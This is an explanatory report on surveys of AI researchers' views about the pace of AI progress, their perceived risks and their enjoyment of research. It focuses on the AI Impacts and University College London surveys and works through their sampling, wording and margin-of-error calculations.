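# How AI researchers feel about the pace of AI progress and about their own work

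## What counts as reluctance, and how it can be measured

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers work at universities and publish at a handful of large conferences. Others work at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers in both groups say they would like AI to advance more slowly, and some say they enjoy their work less than they once did. Evidence about the wish for slower progress comes largely from surveys. Evidence about enjoyment is thinner and consists mostly of essays, interviews and reports from related professions such as mathematics.

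Researchers can want everybody to slow down without wanting to be the only ones who do, so staying in an AI job doesn't show that someone is content with the pace of progress. One researcher's resignation hardly changes the overall pace, but the person who resigns gives up a salary, colleagues and any say in how the employer behaves. Companies face much the same problem. In July 2026, a broad group of industry leaders asked for US government action and international cooperation to manage the pace of AI development because they feared that rival companies and countries would otherwise race into dangerous territory, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026).

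The best-known survey question on pace isolates that wish. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". The options ran from "much slower" to "much faster", and about a third of respondents chose one of the two slower ones. Because respondents were told to assume that no project would fall behind the others, an answer of "slower" doesn't show that they would back a slowdown by one company or country alone. The question is also about humanity's future, not the respondent's own working life, so an exhausted researcher could sincerely answer "faster".

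### Pace, risk and enjoyment

Reluctance can refer to at least three attitudes. A pace preference is a person's stated view on whether AI should develop faster, slower or at its present speed. Perceived risk is how likely and how severe the person thinks the harms will be. Enjoyment is whether the person finds the work itself satisfying. These attitudes often go together, but they don't have to.

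A machine learning lecturer might love her job and think talk of catastrophe is overblown, but still want the field to slow down because any model she spends a year studying is out of date before her paper appears. An engineer at a frontier laboratory might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, but enjoy his work and want progress to speed up, because he expects better models to cure diseases and would rather see a careful company in the lead than a careless one. A doctoral student might have no fears about AI and no complaint about its speed, but find the work dull now that AI agents do the coding that drew the student to the subject.

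A pollster who asked only about catastrophe would record the engineer as reluctant and the other two as content, when nearly the opposite is true.

Wanting AI progress to slow also differs from expecting it to. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Why They're Worried* (2023) interviewed experts who had signed it. Its questionnaire had separate statements that a moratorium is necessary and that it will happen, and separate questions about what excites the signatories in AI and what makes them nervous. A signatory could consistently agree that a pause is necessary, doubt that it will happen, and keep working.

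### What makes research satisfying

Psychologists call it intrinsic motivation when people do something because the activity itself satisfies them, rather than for pay or status. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built self-determination theory around the idea. In an experiment Deci published in 1971, students worked on a block puzzle over three sessions, and he paid one group for its solutions in the second session only. During breaks he timed how long the students kept working on the puzzle by choice. After the pay stopped, the paid group spent less of its free time on the puzzle than it had in the first session. The groups were small, but the measure is a good one because it records what people do when nobody is paying them. People may stay in a well-paid job for the money, so staying is poor evidence that they enjoy it.

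Deci and Ryan argue that intrinsic motivation depends on three needs:

- autonomy, the sense that one's actions are one's own choice
- competence, the sense of being effective and getting better at something difficult
- relatedness, the sense of belonging with other people and mattering to them

Research could stop meeting these needs. A release schedule can take away a researcher's autonomy, as can a rival's paper that forces a group to drop its problem and work on another. Researchers may lose their sense of competence when an AI system does in an hour what took them years to learn. Relatedness, perhaps the easiest need to overlook, can suffer when commercial secrecy stops friends at different companies from talking about their work, or when someone who used to argue with colleagues at a whiteboard now spends the day supervising software.

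The same changes can also increase autonomy and competence. A student who no longer needs a senior engineer's help to run an experiment has gained autonomy, and a theorist who can now test ideas in code may feel more competent. The theory is useful for turning a vague complaint into more exact questions about whether people still choose their problems, feel skilled, and work with others, but it doesn't establish whether AI makes research less enjoyable.

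### Whom the surveys reach

No register of AI researchers exists, so each survey team has to build its own list, which determines whose opinions are surveyed. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest in a series of surveys that Katja Grace has led since 2016. Her team invites people who have recently published at a leading AI venue. For the 2023 round, they collected about 21,800 names from five conferences and one journal and found email addresses for 92% of them. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to limit self-selection by people with strong views on risk. After a pilot showed that payment increased responses, the team offered everyone $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. Of those invited, 15% responded. In the next round, in December 2024, the response rate fell to 10% of 19,874 invitations, according to Portfolio's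 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

A team at University College London surveyed a wider group, people who had posted papers on arXiv, the open online repository where AI researchers share work before or without peer review. This group includes more people at the edges of the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate at 4%, though it comes from a competing survey team and criticizes the London survey.

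Reluctance would matter most among frontier laboratory staff, who are also the hardest to reach. Both lists start from publications, and the companies publish less than they used to. Portfolio relays the AI Impacts team's view that its sample probably underweights researchers at frontier companies for this reason. Company researchers also seem less willing to answer. When Grace and colleagues looked up public details for 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. "Industry" here covers all companies, so the figure is only weak evidence about frontier laboratories.

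Hand-picked expert panels also include few people from frontier AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the judgements of 272 specialists in AI risk. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, nine worked at a frontier AI company. Such small numbers also weaken anonymity, because a colleague may be able to guess who gave an answer from their job title, country and seniority level.

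### Private views and public ones

People sometimes misstate their preferences because of perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran named this "preference falsification" in 1987 and argued that it can make a widely disliked policy look popular. An engineer who privately thinks the company is moving too fast but applauds the next launch with everyone else is falsifying a preference. Social pressure can also lead someone who isn't concerned about AI to claim to be, if their peers see concern as a sign of seriousness.

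Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group privately doubt something, but each mistakenly believes that the others do not. Preference falsification causes it, since colleagues can judge only by what they hear. It can also arise when everybody is honest, for example when a few enthusiasts are loud on social media and the doubters say nothing.

To show that researchers say one thing publicly and think another, a survey team needs to compare anonymous answers with answers given under people's names. It can ask the same people the same question both ways, or randomly assign each person to one condition. An anonymous survey alone cannot show a gap, however candid the answers, because it has no public answers to compare them with.

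Two questionnaires for mathematicians from the autumn of 2026 illustrate the difficulty of comparing private and public opinion. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) gathered anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs. *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) invited mathematicians to answer in public, and asked about their position in the profession and the economy so that readers could see how circumstances affect opinion. Different people answered different questions, so any contrast between the two sets of answers might come from age or job security rather than candour.

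A list experiment gives respondents more protection when even an anonymous form feels risky. The survey team randomly splits respondents into two halves. One half sees four harmless statements and reports only how many are true. The other half does the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "I want my employer to slow down". If the first half averages 2.1 true statements and the second 2.5, about 40% of the second half must have counted the sensitive statement. A person's answer doesn't reveal whether they counted it, unless they report all five or none. The estimate is much less precise than one from a direct question because the harmless statements add noise.

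Measuring pluralistic ignorance requires a different survey design, in which people give their own view and then guess their colleagues'. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used this design with researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents agreed or disagreed with about thirty statements and then predicted, in bands of 20 percentage points, how many of their peers would agree with each. Their predictions were furthest off for the claim that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average they expected 47% to agree, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many of their peers considered most NLP research to be of dubious scientific value. The actual share was 67%, 19 points higher than predicted. Their average prediction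 was almost exactly right on whether language models can understand language.

Such gaps are suggestive, but they could have more ordinary explanations. Respondents with no idea what their colleagues think will tend to pick the middle band, which pulls the average guess towards 50% and can make a lopsided opinion look like a misperceived one. Both of the wrong predictions above were close to 50%. The respondents may also differ from the group whose views they were guessing, which was everyone who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in three years. Only about 5% of those roughly 6,300 people took part, and 73% of those who did were academics. Michael and colleagues concede that the high share of academics could account for part of the mismatch on one question, because 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence, against 58% of people in industry.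 If the people who didn't respond hold different views from those who did, the guesses may have been more accurate than they look.

To find out whether lab staff underestimate one another's doubts about the pace of AI progress, a team would have to run this study design inside the labs and ask about pace.

### How much a percentage can bear

Newspapers usually print a poll with a margin of error. For a share p among n people drawn at random, the 95% margin is

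1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a team drew many such samples and put this margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true share. Suppose a team invites 20,000 researchers, 2,000 answer, and 680 of those, or 34%, want slower progress. The formula gives a margin of about 2.1 percentage points. With only 200 answers, the margin would be 6.6 points. A team needs four times as many answers to halve the margin.

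All of this holds only if the people who answered are a random sample of those invited, but people who receive a survey by email choose whether to answer. If those who answer differ from those who do not, the result has nonresponse bias, which the margin of error does not include. In the example, 18,000 people did not answer. If none of them wants slower progress, the true share among all those invited is 680 out of 20,000, or 3.4%. If all of them do, it is 18,680 out of 20,000, or 93.4%. The survey cannot narrow this range without some assumption about the 90% who did not answer. The width of the range depends only on the response rate, regardless of how many people answered. It would be 85 points at a 15% response rate and 96 points at 4%.

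Neither extreme is plausible, but a smaller difference between those who answered and those who didn't can still skew the result. If 34% of those who answered want slower progress but only 24% of the others do, the true share is 25%, so the survey overstates the share by nine points, more than four times its margin of error.

Reweighting the answers helps a little. Suppose industry staff make up 30% of the people invited but only 20% of those who answer, which is roughly the imbalance Grace and colleagues found. Suppose also that 26% of them want slower progress, compared with 36% of everyone else. Weighting each group by its share of invitations lowers the total from 34% to 33%. This corrects for the difference in response rates between the two groups, but not for the possibility that people with strong feelings in each group were more likely to respond.

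AI Impacts has tried to show that this possibility is remote, at least for its results on risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so even if those who dropped out were the least worried, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similar would still be 5%. People who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI, and so had little reason to seek out the survey, gave the same median as everyone else. These are good arguments that activists did not produce the risk figure, but they apply less well to questions about pace. A researcher too busy to spend 16 minutes on a questionnaire may be busy because the field is moving fast, and could for that reason be either unusually keen on the pace or unusually tired of it.

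## The AI Impacts surveys: do publishing researchers want slower progress?

In the AI Impacts surveys, a large minority of researchers want slower progress. They made up 35% of those who answered the pace question in October 2023 and 34% in December 2024. Between those dates, the share who wanted "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%, and the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable rose from 5% to 10%. These increases may mean that researchers became more reluctant, but some of the change could be sampling error, and the total share who wanted slower progress hardly changed.

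### Four rounds

Katja Grace's team surveyed researchers in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738), 2023 (2,778) and 2024 (1,580), according to AI Impacts. The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, which could have made the later rounds hard to compare with the earlier ones. To check, the team looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The team also keeps nearly all its questions the same from round to round, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

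To cover many topics in a short questionnaire, the team sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. It also randomly assigns people different wordings of the same question. For example, some forecast when machines will be able to do every task, and others forecast when they will be able to do every job. Because the assignment is random, each smaller group still represents everyone who took the survey, but with a larger sampling error.

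AI Impacts sent the 19,874 invitations for the fourth round to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, it received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake, which means it discarded 23%. Grace has criticized the University College London team for apparently excluding 20% of its completed questionnaires, although the reason for the exclusions in her own survey is at least known. The fourth round was smaller than AI Impacts' own 2023 round, although AI Impacts describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The fourth round probably under-represents staff at frontier laboratories.

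The team published the results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before all the advances and events of 2025 and 2026. In an earlier round, in 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. By September 2026 people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Two months later METR, a non-profit research group that studies AI capabilities, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic withheld the most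 important evidence from publication. The December 2024 answers can't show how researchers feel about progress at that speed.

### The pace question

In 2023 the team asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. "Much slower" received 5% of answers, "somewhat slower" 30%, "current speed" 27%, "somewhat faster" 23% and "much faster" 16%. The two faster options total 38% or 39%, depending on rounding.

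Slightly more people wanted faster progress than slower, and the difference was greatest among those with the strongest preferences. Three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower", according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. Four in five chose the current speed or one step faster or slower.

Portfolio reports an almost even split in December 2024, with 34% for faster progress, 29% for the current speed and 34% for slower. Rounding alone can't explain why these figures add up to only 97%, and the missing 3% is larger than the change in the total for "slower". If 9% chose "much slower", about 25% must have chosen "somewhat slower", down from 30%.

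The same results can support opposite headlines. In 2024, 63% of respondents didn't want AI to slow down, and the same share didn't want it to speed up. The median answer in both rounds was the current speed.

"Current speed" also refers to a different pace in each survey. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half. If the field keeps accelerating, a researcher who always prefers the pace of 2020 has to give a more extreme answer each year. Some of the growth in "much slower" could therefore come from people whose preferred speed hasn't changed. Someone who chose "current speed" in both rounds may also have accepted a considerable acceleration in between.

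### Which changes exceed sampling error

For a change between two independent samples, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people who answered. Grace and colleagues don't give the number for the pace question in the main text of their paper, and Portfolio gives none for 2024. Other questions from 2023 suggest what it might be. Several had between 649 and 671 answers, about a quarter of respondents, and a couple had between 1,329 and 1,345, about half. The table shows the margin in each case, in percentage points.

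| Preferred rate | 2023 | 2024 | Change | Margin if half answered | Margin if a quarter answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 9% | +4 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | about 25% | −5 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| All slower | 35% | 34% | −1 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% | +2 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| All faster | 38% | 34% | −4 | 4.2 | 5.9 |

Only the rise in "much slower" exceeds the margin in both cases, and it would do so as long as at least 17% of each round's respondents got the question (roughly 460 people in 2023 and 260 in 2024). The fall in "somewhat slower" exceeds the margin only if about half of respondents answered. The fall in support for faster progress is borderline at best, and chance could easily produce the other two changes.

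Even the rise in "much slower" is less certain than it looks in the table. The four-point rise could be a three-point rise before rounding, which would fall just short of the margin if a quarter of respondents answered. Picking the most striking of five changes also requires a stricter standard than testing one chosen in advance. With the usual correction for five comparisons, the rise easily meets that standard if half of respondents answered, but narrowly misses it if a quarter did.

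The formula also leaves out any change in who responds, and the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the rounds. Suppose 5% of all invited researchers wanted much slower progress in both years, and in 2023 they were as likely to respond as anyone else. They would have had to be about 1.9 times as likely as other invited researchers to respond in 2024 to make up 9% of that year's sample. That would be a big shift in one year, but it isn't impossible for a group that had come to feel strongly about the subject.

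The wish for slower progress seems to have grown stronger among people who already had it, rather than spread to others. The total share who wanted slower progress barely changed, while "much slower" gained about as much as "somewhat slower" lost. But the team didn't follow the same individuals from one round to the next, so it's also possible that some moderates stopped wanting a slowdown while a similar number of people who had been happy with the pace became alarmed by it.

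### Estimates of risk

The team asks about extinction in three ways. The most general question is how likely it is that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to this question rose from 5% to 10%. The mean was 16.2% in 2023, from 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and 18.3% in 2024, according to Portfolio.

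The median doubled while the mean rose by only two points because people tend to give probabilities in round numbers. Many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%, with few in between. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question gave at least 10%, so the median stayed at 5%. Once that share passes half, the median jumps to 10%, even if almost everyone gives the same answer as before.

Combining all three wordings gives a better measure of the shift. The share who gave at least 10% rose from about 46.5% in 2023 (47%, 51% or 41%, depending on the wording) to 51% of 1,489 people in 2024. The rise is between four and five points, against a margin of error of 3.2, assuming the team split people between the wordings in roughly the same way both times. Worry probably did increase, but by much less than "the median doubled" suggests.

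Concern about extremely bad outcomes did not rise steadily across the surveys. Each respondent divides 100% between five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The mean probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, the same as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports for the 2016 survey. The median probability of an extremely good outcome changed more, falling from 20% in 2016, according to the same paper, to 10% in 2022.

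Support for research on AI safety rose between 2016 and 2022 and then levelled off. The team defines this as research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. In 2016, 49% of respondents thought society should give it more priority. The share was 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, and the last of these increases is too small to distinguish from chance. A separate survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also found 68% in favour of more priority, with a broader definition that included making systems more robust and trustworthy. The similar results make it less likely that either figure is due to one team's wording or its choice of whom to invite.

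Safety research is much easier to support than a slowdown, because it doesn't require anyone to give up a project or delay a useful product. A researcher could favour safety research as a way to make rapid progress safe.

### Why more worry did not produce a majority for slowing

Worry grew only a little, which partly explains why support for a slowdown has not reached a majority. A rise of four or five points in the share who see a serious risk would not lift that support from a third to more than half, even if everyone who became worried also decided to favour a slowdown.

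In 2024, about half of respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, but only 34% wanted slower progress. Even if all of that 34% were in the worried half, another 17% of respondents, a third of the worried half, saw the same risk and didn't choose a slower pace.

In 2023, 64% of the researchers surveyed gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from AI. Even among researchers who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Slower progress would also delay the benefits these researchers think are possible, and they may doubt that it would make AI much safer.

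The time frames also differ, since the pace question covers the next five years and two of the three extinction questions have no time limit. Respondents in 2024 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. A researcher who expects the real danger in twenty years might want today's useful but limited systems to improve quickly and progress to slow down later.

Most respondents also worry more about other harms than about extinction. When the team asked in 2024 which scenarios deserve substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 83% chose the spread of false information and 77% chose large-scale manipulation of public opinion, but only 46% chose powerful AI with the wrong goals. In the University College London survey, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. A researcher mainly concerned about deepfakes might prefer rules on how people use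 AI over slower progress.

In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. These respondents could still have concerns of their own, but this view may make them reluctant to side with a public campaign for a slowdown.

All of these explanations fit the published totals, which don't even show whether worried researchers are more likely to want slower progress. In 2023, 35% wanted a slower pace and 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. These could be nearly the same people or two entirely separate groups.

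Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized 2023 data online, and nearly everyone answered the question about long-run outcomes, so an analyst could compare the risk estimates of people who chose each pace. A strong link would suggest that concern about risk leads at least some people to want slower progress. It wouldn't explain why some worried researchers want to continue at the current speed or go faster, because the pace question doesn't cover reasons. Interviews would be a better way to learn those reasons.

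### How wording changes the answers

Forecasts of full automation differ greatly depending on whether the survey asks about tasks or occupations. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but those asked about every occupation put the date at 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In 2024 the dates moved to 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. Forecasts also depended on the question format. The answer for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years when the team named a probability and asked for the number of years, but 34 when it named the years and asked for a probability.

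The extinction questions show a similar inconsistency. One of the narrower versions covers only catastrophes that happen because humans can't control advanced AI. Those can't be more likely than AI catastrophes of all kinds, yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the general one. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

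The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, could not reconcile other answers. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence arrives. Mowshowitz argued that machines able to do everything better than people would be vastly better from the first day. Respondents may have taken "vastly" to mean more than he did, but he has a point that many of them can't have worked through what the definition of high-level machine intelligence implies.

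These problems affect forecasts more than preferences, because researchers can know whether they want slower progress without having consistent predictions about 2047. But Grace and colleagues report only one wording of the question about pace, so nobody knows how much the answers depend on the wording. Support might be lower if the question proposed a binding international limit, and higher if it proposed a pause in training only the most powerful models.

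### Critics and replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear an existential risk, and he objected to questions that presume high-level machine intelligence will be built. The question about long-run outcomes does include that assumption. Respondents who think such machines are a fantasy therefore have to describe the consequences of something they don't expect, and newspapers may report their answers as a forecast. The question about pace doesn't make this assumption, so the objection applies less to it.

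Other critics object to the research's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both also support work on catastrophic risks from AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money pays respondents in order to reduce bias. She adds that half of the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. The choice of topics could still be slanted, but the questions and the 2023 data are public, so critics can check.

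Grace also answers the complaint that people say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In an earlier study by other researchers, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many respondents gave figures well above 5%. Her argument is convincing for the typical answer, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

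The most persistent criticism is that worried people are more likely to respond. When the team sent invitations with different logos in 2022, including the logo of an institute known for warning about AI, response rates stayed between 8% and 9% before reminders. In 2023 only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, which limits how many could be committed safety researchers. The groups that responded least often also differed in their views. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average person and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had done their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that such surveys may attract researchers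 who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, estimated the possible effect of response bias in a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results. He wrote that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the 40% or so who gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance might really be 20%. He considered that a significant revision, though it would still leave one in five researchers with a very serious worry.

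The same reasoning applies to the result on pace. If researchers who want slower progress were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the 34% in the 2024 sample would correspond to about 20% of those invited. If they were half as likely, it would correspond to 51%. So a majority of those invited could want slower progress only if those who do were at most about half as likely to respond as the rest.

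The little direct evidence available suggests the opposite. In 2024 the team gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why, and twelve used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI progress. If many of the others who didn't take part felt the same way, the survey overstates the wish for a slowdown, but twelve explanations are far too few to estimate by how much.

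## The University College London survey: optimism about AI, doubts about speed

In the summer of 2024, about half a year before the latest AI Impacts survey, a team in University College London's science and technology studies department surveyed a larger and more varied group of AI researchers. About four in ten disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, so most of those who opposed developing it as quickly as possible did not hold that view.

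### Who took part

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 papers posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, offered no payment, and sent two reminders. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024.

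O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 people finished it, or 5.3% of those invited, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 of them, or 4.3% of those invited. By comparison, AI Impacts analysed answers from 8% of the people it invited in December 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues call their 7.6% rate similar to the 8% in an earlier survey of US scientists by Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*. But Bao counted only people who had completed at least 80% of the questionnaire, so the two rates are less similar than they appear.

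The team says it kept completed questionnaires from people who ticked "yes" on the consent form. If it applied no other test, more than a thousand people answered every question without agreeing to take part, which seems like a lot.

Of those who remained, 77% worked at universities or research organizations, 71% had a doctorate, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI. They worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States. Because the team invited every author of a paper, not just the main one, the sample can include a radiologist who once helped a computer scientist label scans, or a sociologist who studies chatbots. Such people may have opinions about how fast AI should advance, but AI progress is less likely to have ended one of their research projects. The sample also includes company researchers, but the published results don't separate frontier laboratories from other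 companies.

### What "as quickly as possible" measures

The team asked how much people agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten disagreed, 29% agreed, and about three in ten took neither side. The 11-point gap between those who disagreed and those who agreed is far larger than chance would produce in a sample this size, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points for the gap. A difference in who responds could explain it more easily. If people who disagreed were 1.4 times as likely to complete the survey as people who agreed, the two groups would be equally large among everyone invited.

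The four in ten who disagreed can't be compared directly with the third or so who wanted slower progress in the AI Impacts surveys, because the questions were different. Grace and colleagues asked people to choose a speed relative to the present one, while the London team asked whether AI should go as fast as possible. Researchers who like the current speed, or who want somewhat faster progress with time for safety tests, should disagree with the London statement even though they don't want AI to slow down.

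If people had taken the statement literally, though, far more than 40% should have rejected it. Only 16% of researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey wanted "much faster" progress, and some of them would presumably accept a delay for a good reason. Yet 29% of the London sample endorsed maximum speed. The samples differ, but the likelier explanation is that many people took the statement as a general question about whether speed is good. Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, could also have inflated the 29%. The team could have checked for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that AI should develop more slowly than it does now.

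The London question also doesn't ask respondents to assume that every project speeds up or slows down together. Someone who expects a rival country to go as fast as it can regardless might reluctantly agree with it, but tell AI Impacts that they would prefer a slower pace for everyone.

Some of the people who disagreed may have cared more about the direction of AI than its speed. A majority of the sample thought the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Respondents were also much keener on government funding for AI in healthcare and education than in the military. A researcher with these views might object to developing AI as quickly as possible under its present owners but still welcome rapid progress in medical AI.

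### Believing that AGI is inevitable

About half of the sample (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is inevitable. Another 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first report on the survey, lists a "sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings, a description that fits about half of the sample. The questionnaire didn't define AGI and had no question about when it would arrive, so those who agreed may have been thinking of anything from five years to two centuries.

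Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk as their greatest worry, and less likely to name hype (2%, compared with 10% of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable). This is some evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe leads researchers to want a slowdown, although the people in this group who worried about existential risk may not be the same ones who wanted speed.

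Researchers who believe that nobody can stop AGI may favour speed because they think holding back would only let someone less careful get there first. Alternatively, excitement about AI may lead people both to want it soon and to be confident that it will succeed. The survey took place only once, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Believing that AGI is inevitable doesn't oblige anyone to hurry towards it, since people can think something is inevitable and still want to delay it.

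A smaller survey suggests that researchers can expect AGI while doubting that the industry's current approach will produce it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) polled its community for a report that a panel of 24 researchers worked on between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Asked to choose, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

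That second result is weak evidence that respondents want slower progress. Hardly anyone wants a system with an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and someone could want acceptable systems as fast as engineers can build them. AAAI (2025) also had a small sample of 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% were mainly in academia, and 19% were in corporate research. Respondents could skip whole topics, and only 36%, or about 170 people, answered the questions in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*.

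### Optimism and ambivalence

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% of their respondents thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks. Tech Brew reports that 54% thought there were more benefits than risks and 33% thought the two were roughly equal. The 33% can also be grouped with those who saw more risks, which gives 42% who thought the risks were at least as great as the benefits. Still, respondents who saw more benefits outnumbered those who saw more risks by six to one. Asked about particular benefits, 75% of respondents chose better access to education and 72% chose making jobs easier.

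The published totals show that many of these people nevertheless had doubts about speed. Roughly 40% of the sample disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible. Even if that included everyone who thought the risks greater and the 4% who fit none of the three groups, those people would account for only 13 percentage points. So at least 27% of the whole sample disagreed while thinking that the benefits equal or exceed the risks. The real share is probably higher, since some of those who thought the risks greater will have neither agreed nor disagreed.

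Bao's survey gives a better idea of what such people think. It covered 2,352 US scientists who had been the main contact on an AI-related journal article between 2010 and 2020. Bao asked how likely AI was to have good effects, such as improving people's health, and bad ones, such as worsening inequality. Bao then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, which Bao calls ambivalent, made up 41% of the scientists and expected both large benefits and large risks.

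The word "ambivalent" can mislead because it ordinarily describes someone who feels torn, and some psychologists measure ambivalence by asking people whether they feel that way. Bao measured only what people expect AI to do. A scientist can be sure that AI will both cure diseases and put people out of work without feeling torn about it. So the 41% is good evidence that optimism and concern often go together, but weak evidence about how researchers feel.

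The size of the ambivalent group seems fairly stable. A later article by Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard put it at 40.9%, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. The other groups are much less stable. Sceptics, who expect large risks and small benefits, made up 21% of scientists in Bao's dissertation but 9.5% in the article, while the share with middling views rose from 9% to 28.8%. With this method, the groups depend on how the analyst sets up the model, so the exact share of sceptics deserves little weight.

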